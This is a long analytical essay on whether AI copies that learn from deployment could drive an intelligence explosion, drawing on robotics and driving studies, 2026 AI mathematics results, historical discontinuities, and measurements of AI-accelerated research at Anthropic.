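Better predictions also didn't always lead to better driving. In a simulator, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped increasing at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues think this was partly because people seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings didn't show the model how to recover from its own errors. Copies at work would record their own errors, which is an advantage over learning from human examples.

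The mix of experience matters as well as the amount. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that prediction error followed a power law in training computation, as the model and its data grew together, but couldn't establish whether driving performance did the same. It notes that uninteresting cases, such as driving straight, dominate the data, and raises the question of whether harder cases would teach the model more. An earlier study suggests they would. It found that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). So a developer that could pick out the rare cases in its copies' experience might gain much more from each extra copy than an average over all their work implies.

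Factory data give a rough value for α in human work. In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time cumulative production doubled. If capability means output per hour of labour, α is about 0.32, and the feedback loop would run away only if β were above 3. But factories also improved their tools and designs, so some of the gain came from something closer to research than to experience on the job.

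The results from robots are much more favourable. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that when a fleet packing phones grew from 16 robots to 96, its failure rate fell from 13.3% to 1.7%. Six times as many robots produced a model that went eight times as long between failures, which implies an α above 1. The estimate is very uncertain because the lower rate rests on two failures in 120 trials. Packing the same box repeatedly is also like the job of the clerk with a fixed set of requests, where the unfamiliar share falls much faster than in a job with a long tail.

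That study trained a separate model for each job. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 robots shared a single model for eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The model's average success rate reached 95% as the robots accumulated experience. People sometimes stepped in to correct the robots, so not all of that experience came from the copies.

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) asked whether practice on some tasks would improve a shared model on tasks it had never practised. The system pooled all the robots' attempts at many tasks. Some versions also trained a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. The model then either chose the action the critic rated highest or learned to produce such actions directly.

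A model trained with a critic improved on tasks it hadn't practised as the number and variety of its training tasks grew, and it kept its earlier abilities. Training only on successful attempts carried over to new tasks much less. The training tasks had to include ones that called for different solutions. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a similar finding for robots that learn by imitation. Their performance in new settings improved roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects in their training.

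If this holds for other kinds of work, α depends on where the next copy goes. The millionth copy working as a consultant may add almost nothing, while the first copy in an unfamiliar occupation would improve the model at that job and related ones. This favours Patel's argument, since the copies would spread through the whole economy. But Korniak and colleagues point out that the new tasks have to be related to the ones the model practised, and tax law and plumbing have far less in common than two jobs that involve moving objects around.

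## Whether a model that can do every job is superintelligent

Patel concluded in June 2025 that a single model that had learned every job in the economy might be superintelligent in practice. But being competent at a thousand jobs is different from being better than anyone at one of them. A doctor who could also repair boilers and file tax returns would be very unusual, yet those extra skills would not help a patient whose illness had baffled the best specialists.

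### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, summarises the three forms he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system, including companies and scientific fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

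Each form of superintelligence suits different tasks. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Having many minds helps when they can work on separate parts at once. Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a collective superintelligence could design a cleverer system, though the explosion would then be research-driven.

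Patel's premises imply that there would be many copies of the model, but not necessarily that each would work faster than a person. At 50 tokens a second, GPT-5 would have needed between 33 minutes and five and a half hours for a software task that took a person an hour.

### The median worker in every occupation

If the first three premises are true, the result could be a model that equals the median worker in every occupation and isn't better than that at anything.

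No person has ever been able to do so many jobs. But in every occupation, about half the workers would do the job better than the model, so it wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Running 40 million copies wouldn't change this, because together they would resemble the workforce of a large country, which falls far short of outperforming every existing institution.

The median model would still have an advantage in work that crosses occupations. A team of n specialists has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people who may need to explain things to each other, which is 10 pairs in a team of five and 190 in a team of twenty. A single model with all the skills could skip most of these explanations and would lose less information in handovers. It would be cheaper and quicker than the team, but the team could eventually produce the same work.

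### The knowledge of every leading practitioner

If a model held the tacit knowledge of the leading practitioners in every field and could use all of it on one problem, it would be hard to deny that the model was superintelligent, even if it never outperformed the best practitioner in any single field. Asked by a city why a bridge was cracking, the model would notice everything that the best metallurgist, traffic engineer and construction fraud investigator would each notice. A committee of the three could not fully match it, because they could not put all their tacit knowledge into words for one another.

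Pooled experience would provide part of this. With enough copies at work, the model would encounter far more of a job's rare situations than any veteran had, and would handle them more reliably when they recurred. But people often value leading practitioners for handling cases nobody has seen before, or for changing how everyone else does the job. The copies' pooled experience would include no examples of either until one of the copies had done it.

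Talent may be another obstacle. All copies of the model start from the same weights, and if those weights lack whatever made the best surgeon so good, performing a million more operations may not provide it.

The expert model would also have to use the right knowledge when nothing in the question points to it. The evidence on pooling doesn't cover this. Liang and colleagues distilled six specialists into one model and measured each skill with tests specific to it. Their results show that one model can hold several skills, but not that it would draw on metallurgy to answer a question about traffic.

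### How breadth might produce depth

In his January 2025 essay on automated firms, Patel gave several reasons why being digital might make AI workers more than just competent. One is that a firm could copy them. It could have a million equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's most celebrated engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. And because the firm could spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give the model an education that would be absurd for one employee, such as a doctorate in every relevant field.

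Copying a top-skilled model multiplies its skill, but a model has to reach that level first. The January essay could assume that one had, whereas the June argument starts from a learner that may never become that good.

Selecting the best copy might help. Suppose 10,000 copies work as tax accountants for a year and their abilities end up normally distributed. The best copy would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the developer could replace all the others with copies of it. Starting with a million copies would raise this only to about 4.9. The standard deviation would probably be small, since the copies differ only in their experience at work. The copy with the best record also may not be the most able, since it may just have had the easiest clients.

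Patel also expected AIs to communicate with almost no misunderstanding, because they could exchange their internal representations (the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers) instead of translating their thoughts into words. But he noted in a footnote that putting a thought into words forces the speaker to compress it, which may be how information becomes insight. Zeng and colleagues' shared bank of lessons gives this doubt some support, since Codex's lessons about reading documents helped it only after they were condensed into general rules.

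Patel's remaining reason is the size of the AI population. He quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains that innovate more when ideas spread freely among many minds. An automated firm would have millions of minds and, if Patel is right about communication, ideas would spread among them with almost no barriers.

The history of science is less encouraging. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, said he had counted significant advances from 1800 to 2000 and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total hardly changed. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can read only so many papers and most new work goes unnoticed. Another commenter, who had done research on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made.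 The first prize-winning experiment needed a sheet of graphene and a few wires, while a publishable one some years later needed several perfectly clean layers stacked in exact positions.

Pooling could speed up science enormously if PhilGoetz is right, because every copy could know what all the others had found, but if the graphene researcher is right, even perfect communication would help much less, because the remaining problems would be just as hard. PhilGoetz had not published his counts, and another participant in the discussion pointed out that both explanations fit the known facts.

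### Knowledge without discoveries

Current models have one kind of breadth, because they have memorised much of what people have written. In April 2025, Patel asked why this had not led to discoveries. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice when facts from two fields together implied something new. As far as he knew, no model had ever done this.

Patel discussed two answers. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people also miss obvious connections, such as the one between "celebrity" and "celebrated", until they happen to think of both words at once. He said a model would, like people, have to search slowly because there are so many possible combinations. Patel replied that people do find such connections, despite knowing far less than models do. Eric Schmidt (not the former chief executive of Google) doubted that widely read people had left many easy connections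 to find. Patel thought this implausible, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of known facts.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of facts. This supports Alexander's argument as much as Patel's, because a model has more pairs to search through. Ten million facts make about 5 × 10¹³ pairs. Considering each pair for 100 tokens would take 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or nearly nine months of OpenAI's total output at its September 2025 rate, as estimated by Epoch AI. Considering every set of three facts would take more than two million years at that rate. A model therefore needs some sense of which facts are worth combining and some way to judge the results.

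Deployment might help a model discover things that people don't already know. A copy that works in a hospital learns both what the doctors know and which problems they can't solve, so it has a better idea of where to search. Text also describes many unsolved problems, but seldom the ones that people have stopped noticing because they work around them every day.

Patel saw that the models' lack of discoveries supported two opposite conclusions. One was that the models might not really be intelligent, since such an advantage had led to so little. The other was that they might lack only one ingredient and would quickly overtake people once they had it. He suspected that the ingredient was learning efficiency, which he considered basically the same as creativity. His example of extreme learning efficiency was Einstein, who generalised from a few thought experiments and some murky observations.

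If he was right, the median model could hardly exist. A model that learned as efficiently as a person would also be as creative as a person, and would have far more knowledge to draw on. So if the first premise held, the model would have much of the depth that pooling can't provide.

### The discoveries of 2026

In 2026, models began to make discoveries in mathematics. Smithsonian Magazine reports that an OpenAI model found a clever solution to a 1946 problem, one of many named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a much larger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and spins faster as its core shrinks, until the equations break down after a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)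 said that the proof, if it held up, would be by far the most important yet by an AI model.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems. The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once and took 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) calculates that these would have cost $6 to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

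That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Many agents with the skill of capable mathematicians, working in parallel and sharing what they found, might have produced the proof without any of them reasoning in a way that people can't. Human mathematicians were also getting close to a proof. Martin Hairer, of the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone had expected this problem to be the next of the seven to be solved. The result is good evidence of collective ability and speed, but weaker evidence of quality superintelligence.

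Outsiders have checked some of the year's results much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a version in Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. The code ran as expected, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the community seemed to accept the proof as correct. In October, however, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times.

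On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying modern physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

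In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the statement in the code matches the Riemann hypothesis. The two articles may be describing different checks. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. On the same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a further Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid with no outside force. No outsider had checked that result.

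Even if only the September proof holds up, Patel's puzzle no longer holds in its original form. The proof also counts against his guess about creativity. Unless OpenAI's unreleased model needs far fewer examples than other models do, AI achieved depth in mathematics before it could learn as humans do, by solving a problem that had been open for decades. It also did so without a model that could do every job.

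It is unclear whether the proof came from breadth. A proof that joined distant fields would be what Patel had been looking for, but mathematicians can't yet say whether this one does. Gómez-Serrano complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine.

The proof is also weak evidence about pooling experience. The agents were copies of one model that shared partial results while working on one set of problems for less than four days, not copies that had spent months in different workplaces. They sent 2.7 million messages during the Navier–Stokes work, about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. People also helped to spread the ideas. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares his team to a bumble bee cross-pollinating the groups of agents. The agents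 were therefore far from sharing everything without loss. Mathematicians can also use Lean to reject a bad argument within hours, whereas a bad legal strategy may take years to fail.

Pooled experience may nevertheless have played a part. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and their sessions with OpenAI's Codex contained drafts of the project. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before the pair released it. But The Pioneer reports that the company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation. If the data did help, the model learned from two experts as they worked and used what it learned to finish before them.

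## Whether the gain would come suddenly

In June 2025, Patel predicted a huge discontinuity in the value of the models, which could jump even if their capability rose steadily. The number of jobs that AI does could lag behind both.

### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which continued until 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump came 95 years early. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate and one of more than 100 years is large. Either is robust if it clearly breaks with the earlier trend. Under AI Impacts' (2019) method, progress that only makes up for a stall doesn't count.

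The project examined 38 trends in areas such as ship size, explosives and bridge spans. It chose them because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its results are a rough upper limit on how common jumps are. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The two AI trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years' progress, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

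AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers reasons why human-level AI might be an exception. One is that humans are far more successful than other hominids despite being separated from them by little evolutionary time, so a small improvement in the ability to learn from one another might have enormous effects. But as Patel himself pointed out, early humans took a very long time to turn their advantages into dominance.

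Ten years is a demanding standard in a field that moves as fast as AI. According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, about 17 times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A sudden gain of two years' progress would be startling but still fall far short of a moderate discontinuity.

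The last major change in how models learn came in September 2024 with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index that month, and o1 scored 142.7 in December, though the scores are uncertain by a few points. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, that gain would have taken nine months, so o1 arrived about six months early. The faster pace mattered more than the jump, because Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

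According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a sudden jump often reflects a more basic change in the pace of progress. For example, the airspeed record set by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956 was 19 years ahead of the trend, but the record also began to rise by 129 miles an hour each year instead of 16.

Learning on the job should also change the pace of progress more than it causes a jump. When a developer switches it on, the copies know only what they knew before, and their capability rises as they gain experience. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently released a model every 51 days on average. For one release to be ten years ahead of the trend, progress since the previous release would have to be more than 70 times as fast as before. With weekly updates, it would have to be more than 500 times as fast.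 So if the developer updated the model often, capability could rise at an explosive rate without a discontinuity.

### Why value could jump when capability doesn't

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace explains that aircraft had been gradually improving in speed and range for sixteen years, but their speed made no difference to the Atlantic record until one of them could fly the whole way, so the record jumped.

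An employer's decision to hand over a job could work the same way. A model that learns a client's preferences but forgets them every few weeks still needs a human supervisor. Once it is reliable enough to work alone, the employer benefits from everything else it can do. Patel adds that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so models might add little until they match those people and then a great deal. He also expects companies to take on AI workers much faster than human ones, because a new copy could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who had already tested the model would run little risk of a bad hire.

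The historical record gives less support to a jump in value than to a jump in a single feature. In the AI Impacts data, 11 of 16 trends in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, had a large jump, but none of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had one. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they were more cost-effective than earlier explosives. The SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The samples are small, and several of the feature trends measure nearly the same thing, including four kinds of record for tall structures. Still, the ability to learn on the job is a feature of a model, and a sudden improvement in it wouldn't guarantee an equally sudden rise in the model's value.

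Employers also have different thresholds for different jobs. A firm might let a model draft invoices long before letting it negotiate a merger, so value would probably rise in many steps as the model became good enough for one job after another.

The recent growth of AI coding agents shows how steep such a rise can be. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue from May 2025, when its coding agent, Claude Code, went on general release, to August 2026. Over the same period, the Epoch index kept rising at its usual rate. Cloutier and colleagues write that most experts date the era of AI agents from the release of Claude Opus 4.5, because it was reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. The growth in revenue took 15 months, but it is good evidence that value can rise steeply while capability climbs steadily, and it happened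 without any model that could learn a job as a person does.

The number of jobs that AI does is harder to increase suddenly, because each copy of an AI needs computing power and developers' chips are already busy. A developer could move copies from answering casual questions to better-paid work within days. To expand further, it would have to wait for new data centres.

### The case for an overhang

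Forecasters use the term "overhang" for built-up resources that nobody can fully use until a missing piece arrives. That piece then has a large effect at once because everything else is ready. Developers already have chips, paying customers, and models with access to those customers' email, files and software. A developer that found a working method of continual learning could therefore switch it on in millions of sessions without finding any new customers.

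*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* applies the idea mainly to the models themselves. It argues that the missing pathway from the input to the weights may be closer than most people assume, and that adding it could cause a step change in general capability. Its evidence comes from Titans and from Hope, the model built on Nested Learning.

One experiment tested whether a model could learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model with all the material in its input lost much of what it had learned about the first language when the second was introduced. Researchers then added blocks of weights that updated at different speeds. With three levels of these blocks, the model did nearly as well as when it had only one language to learn.

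That is a case of learning without forgetting, but a job requires far more skills than learning two languages does. Hope also scored above 90% on a test with ten million tokens of input, after additional training for the test. The test requires a model to find and combine facts scattered through a long text, so a high score shows good memory more than growing skill. The experiments also used small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, even fewer than Hope. For some tests, including those on learning new categories one after another, the researchers adapted an existing model with 8 billion weights. These results don't show that the method would work in a frontier model.

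The essay's statement that no frontier model learns in its weights needs a qualification, since Cursor retrains all the weights of its coding agent every few hours. But it does this centrally, from records of many users' sessions, and the individual copies don't change their own weights as they work.

Other things are not quite ready either, because a method that gave each customer its own weights would lose most of the saving that comes from copies sharing one set. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes separately and shares among many users. Relying on shared updates is less of a problem for Patel's argument than for other uses of continual learning, because existing servers can deliver a pooled update to everyone at once.

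In a reply to the essay, one reader suggested that models lacked the right training data to learn from experience. Developers train them on books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving. Titans might already be able to learn crudely from experience if trained on enough examples of that kind. If so, the overhang is larger than the essay claims, since the design already exists. But collecting the examples would be slow and expensive, and a model trained on half of them would presumably learn about half as well as it could, which suggests that improvement would be gradual.

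Existing products have also used up part of the overhang, since many already save notes between sessions. A new method that stores what a model learns in its weights would replace these notes, so the immediate gain would be its improvement over the notes, which already preserve a good deal of information.

### Learning that arrives in stages

In December 2025, Patel predicted that continual learning would improve gradually, as in-context learning has. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but GPT-3 did not solve in-context learning. Models have since become much better at understanding long inputs and can accept far more text, and there is still room for improvement. Patel thinks that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars,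 without having automated all office work.

Commercial pressure should also make the gains more gradual. Patel expected a flawed version to come first, giving everyone some warning, because companies have reason to release any improvement quickly.

Kokotajlo's scenario has similar stages but much less time between them, about six months, which might not seem gradual to someone whose job depended on the outcome. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he dates the improvised weekly and daily training to early 2027 and the more elegant method to around the middle of that year.

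By March 2026, Cursor was updating its agent on a five-hour cycle, faster than the daily updates in this scenario, yet each new version was only slightly better than the last. Cursor could therefore update a model frequently on real work before the model could learn much from each update. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the average interval between releases at the frontier laboratories fell from 213 days in the period that ended in 2024 to 51 days in the era of agents. Agents also got better at keeping notes within procedures that people had designed. All of this fits Patel's picture of partial methods that improve over time. It is weaker evidence against a later jump, because slow progress with retraining and notes is a poor guide to how well an entirely new method would work.

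### Whether the first developer would pull away

Satya Nadella said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it would be "game set match" if one model saw all the data and learned continually, but he didn't expect that to happen. He compared models to databases, of which customers have always used several kinds for different purposes. He thought continual learning would give some models an advantage from their data, but not in every field, country and type of business at once. He suggested that model companies might suffer a winner's curse, since a customer with good data could take a freely available model and train it further.

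Nadella has an interest in this view, because Microsoft rents computing power to customers who use many different models. But usage in 2026 supports him. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that models from five Chinese companies held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. All five were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model. When a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer doesn't see the work and has no experience to pool. No company is close to seeing all the data, although OpenRouter's rankings overstate open-weight models' share of all usage because, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

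Patel gives a different reason to expect competition to continue. Once a company releases a partial solution, other laboratories can experiment with it, work out how it was done and improve on it slightly. He points out that people also expected user engagement and synthetic data to give the leader a growing advantage, but competition became fiercer. He suspects that laboratories catch up by hiring one another's staff, hearing rumours or reverse-engineering products.

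Leads have become shorter. GPT-4 was at the top of the Epoch index for about a year, and o1 for just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. From February 2024, the top place changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. These figures are for single models, so a company could lead for longer with successive models. GPT-4's long lead also suggests that an unusually large advance can still take rivals a year to match.

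Rivals without the most computing power have stayed behind, but the gap has not grown. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag on some skills, including six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, although poor service from the companies that host open models may inflate the gap on private benchmarks.

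Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took eight and a half months to match the first leading reasoning model and just under five months to match the first leading agent. By then the leading models had improved, and the researchers still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work to an open model that beat it on their benchmarks.

### Copying experience

All these figures concern rivals that copied methods or trained on a leader's outputs. Pooled experience might be harder to copy, because a researcher who changes employers can take an idea with her but not what a million copies of an AI learned in different workplaces.

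Rivals need time to copy even an idea. Epoch AI notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months, and that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. A rival that understood a new method immediately might still need about three months to train a model with it. If copies of the leader's model were learning throughout that time, the rival's model would start with much less experience.

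A rival could try to obtain the experience by questioning the leader's model and training on the answers. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude this way. That would cover more than 5,000 occupations if each took as many tokens as Liang and colleagues needed to distil one of their specialists. But their best method requires the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which a developer can withhold from its customers. Training only on finished answers recovered far less of what the specialists had gained. A developer might therefore be able to pool what its own copies learn far more completely than a rival could extract it.

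Other results are better for the rival. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1 scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for R1. However, Epoch AI warns that distilled models often do worse when a task depends on recalling a lot of knowledge, and much of what copies learn at work would be knowledge of rare cases. The leader could also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers. Anthropic claims that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through large-scale distillation of American models. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but if it is right, a leader that prevented such distillation could extend its lead.

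A rival can also gather its own experience, so an early start matters less over time unless the leader gets more of the work. If two developers run equal numbers of copies and one starts six months earlier, the first has twice as much experience as the second after its first year. Five years after the second developer starts, the first has only 10% more.

The feedback loop between capability and customers could give the leading developer more of the work. In the simple model used earlier, capability grows as experience to the power α, and the number of copies grows as capability to the power β. If αβ is below 1, the ratio between the two developers' experience shrinks towards 1. If αβ equals 1, the ratio stays the same. If αβ is greater than 1, the ratio grows, so the leader pulls away under the same condition that makes the loop explosive. This assumes that customers judge each model separately.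 If they compare the two and switch to the better one, the leader could pull away even if αβ is 1 or less.

For now, a shortage of chips would limit the leader. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more computing power than any other AI laboratory, but only around a tenth of what the industry had sold. Even if every employer had wanted OpenAI's model, the company couldn't have served them all. Many would have had to use copies of a rival's model, which would then have learned from the work.

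## How it compares with an explosion driven by AI research

In a research-driven explosion, AI systems would find better ways to build and train AI. In a deployment-driven one, the learning method could stay the same while the model gained experience from more and more work.

| | Driven by AI research | Driven by deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Better models find better algorithms, which produce better models | Better models get more work, which gives them more experience |
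| Scarce input | Ideas and experiments | Experience of real jobs |
| Where it happens | Inside a few laboratories | In workplaces across the economy |
| Who could see it | Laboratory staff and anyone they let in | Employers, workers and competitors |
| What could stop it | Ideas that get harder to find, or too few chips for experiments | Customers who keep their data, experience that teaches little new, or too few chips for copies |

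In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the research loop could keep accelerating without additional chips, so a laboratory could go through the whole process on machines it already had. They warn that extremely dangerous abilities might emerge before the world was ready for them, even if capability rose without sudden jumps.

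The research loop has to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI research also needs chips. The paper cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of the researchers might be left waiting for results. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training a model from scratch takes months, but find possible ways around both.

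Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more skeptical. It predicts that AI models will become central to AI development, but that loss and repetition will increase as laboratories add agents and computing power. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

A deployment-driven explosion would be much harder to hide than one driven by AI research, because employers would notice the model improving at the work they use it for, and rivals would lose contracts to it. Customers could also slow the explosion by refusing to share their records, but they have no such control over what a laboratory does with its own research agents.

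### The evidence from 2026

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that some apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model, and others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point.

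Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research and development is automated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates work from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and nothing was at level 5.

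To produce these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records made in July and sorted them into categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A person might have rated the same work differently. The index also doesn't measure speed. If every piece of work has to wait for a human reviewer, tasks can move up to level 4 without being finished any sooner. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

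OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research under this definition. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Whether any of this has sped up progress is harder to establish. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after an 11-week investigation. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that the company had not released. The Indian Express'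 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The two findings are compatible because METR compared Anthropic's progress with its earlier progress, while Anthropic compared it with what the company could do now without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than double.

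Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates may be too high, and in May METR had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Even if the figure is accurate, the overall gain could be modest. If AI made two fifths of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.6 times as fast.

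METR's estimate also depends heavily on its method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier years may have been unusually slow.

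An acceleration could also come from a good human idea. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models. Reasoning models don't explain METR's result very well, because most of the period METR used for comparison, from March 2024 to October 2025, came after the first one. The acceleration METR found is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The acceleration was also nearly invisible from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one step up with Mythos. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report from the company. He defended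 the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

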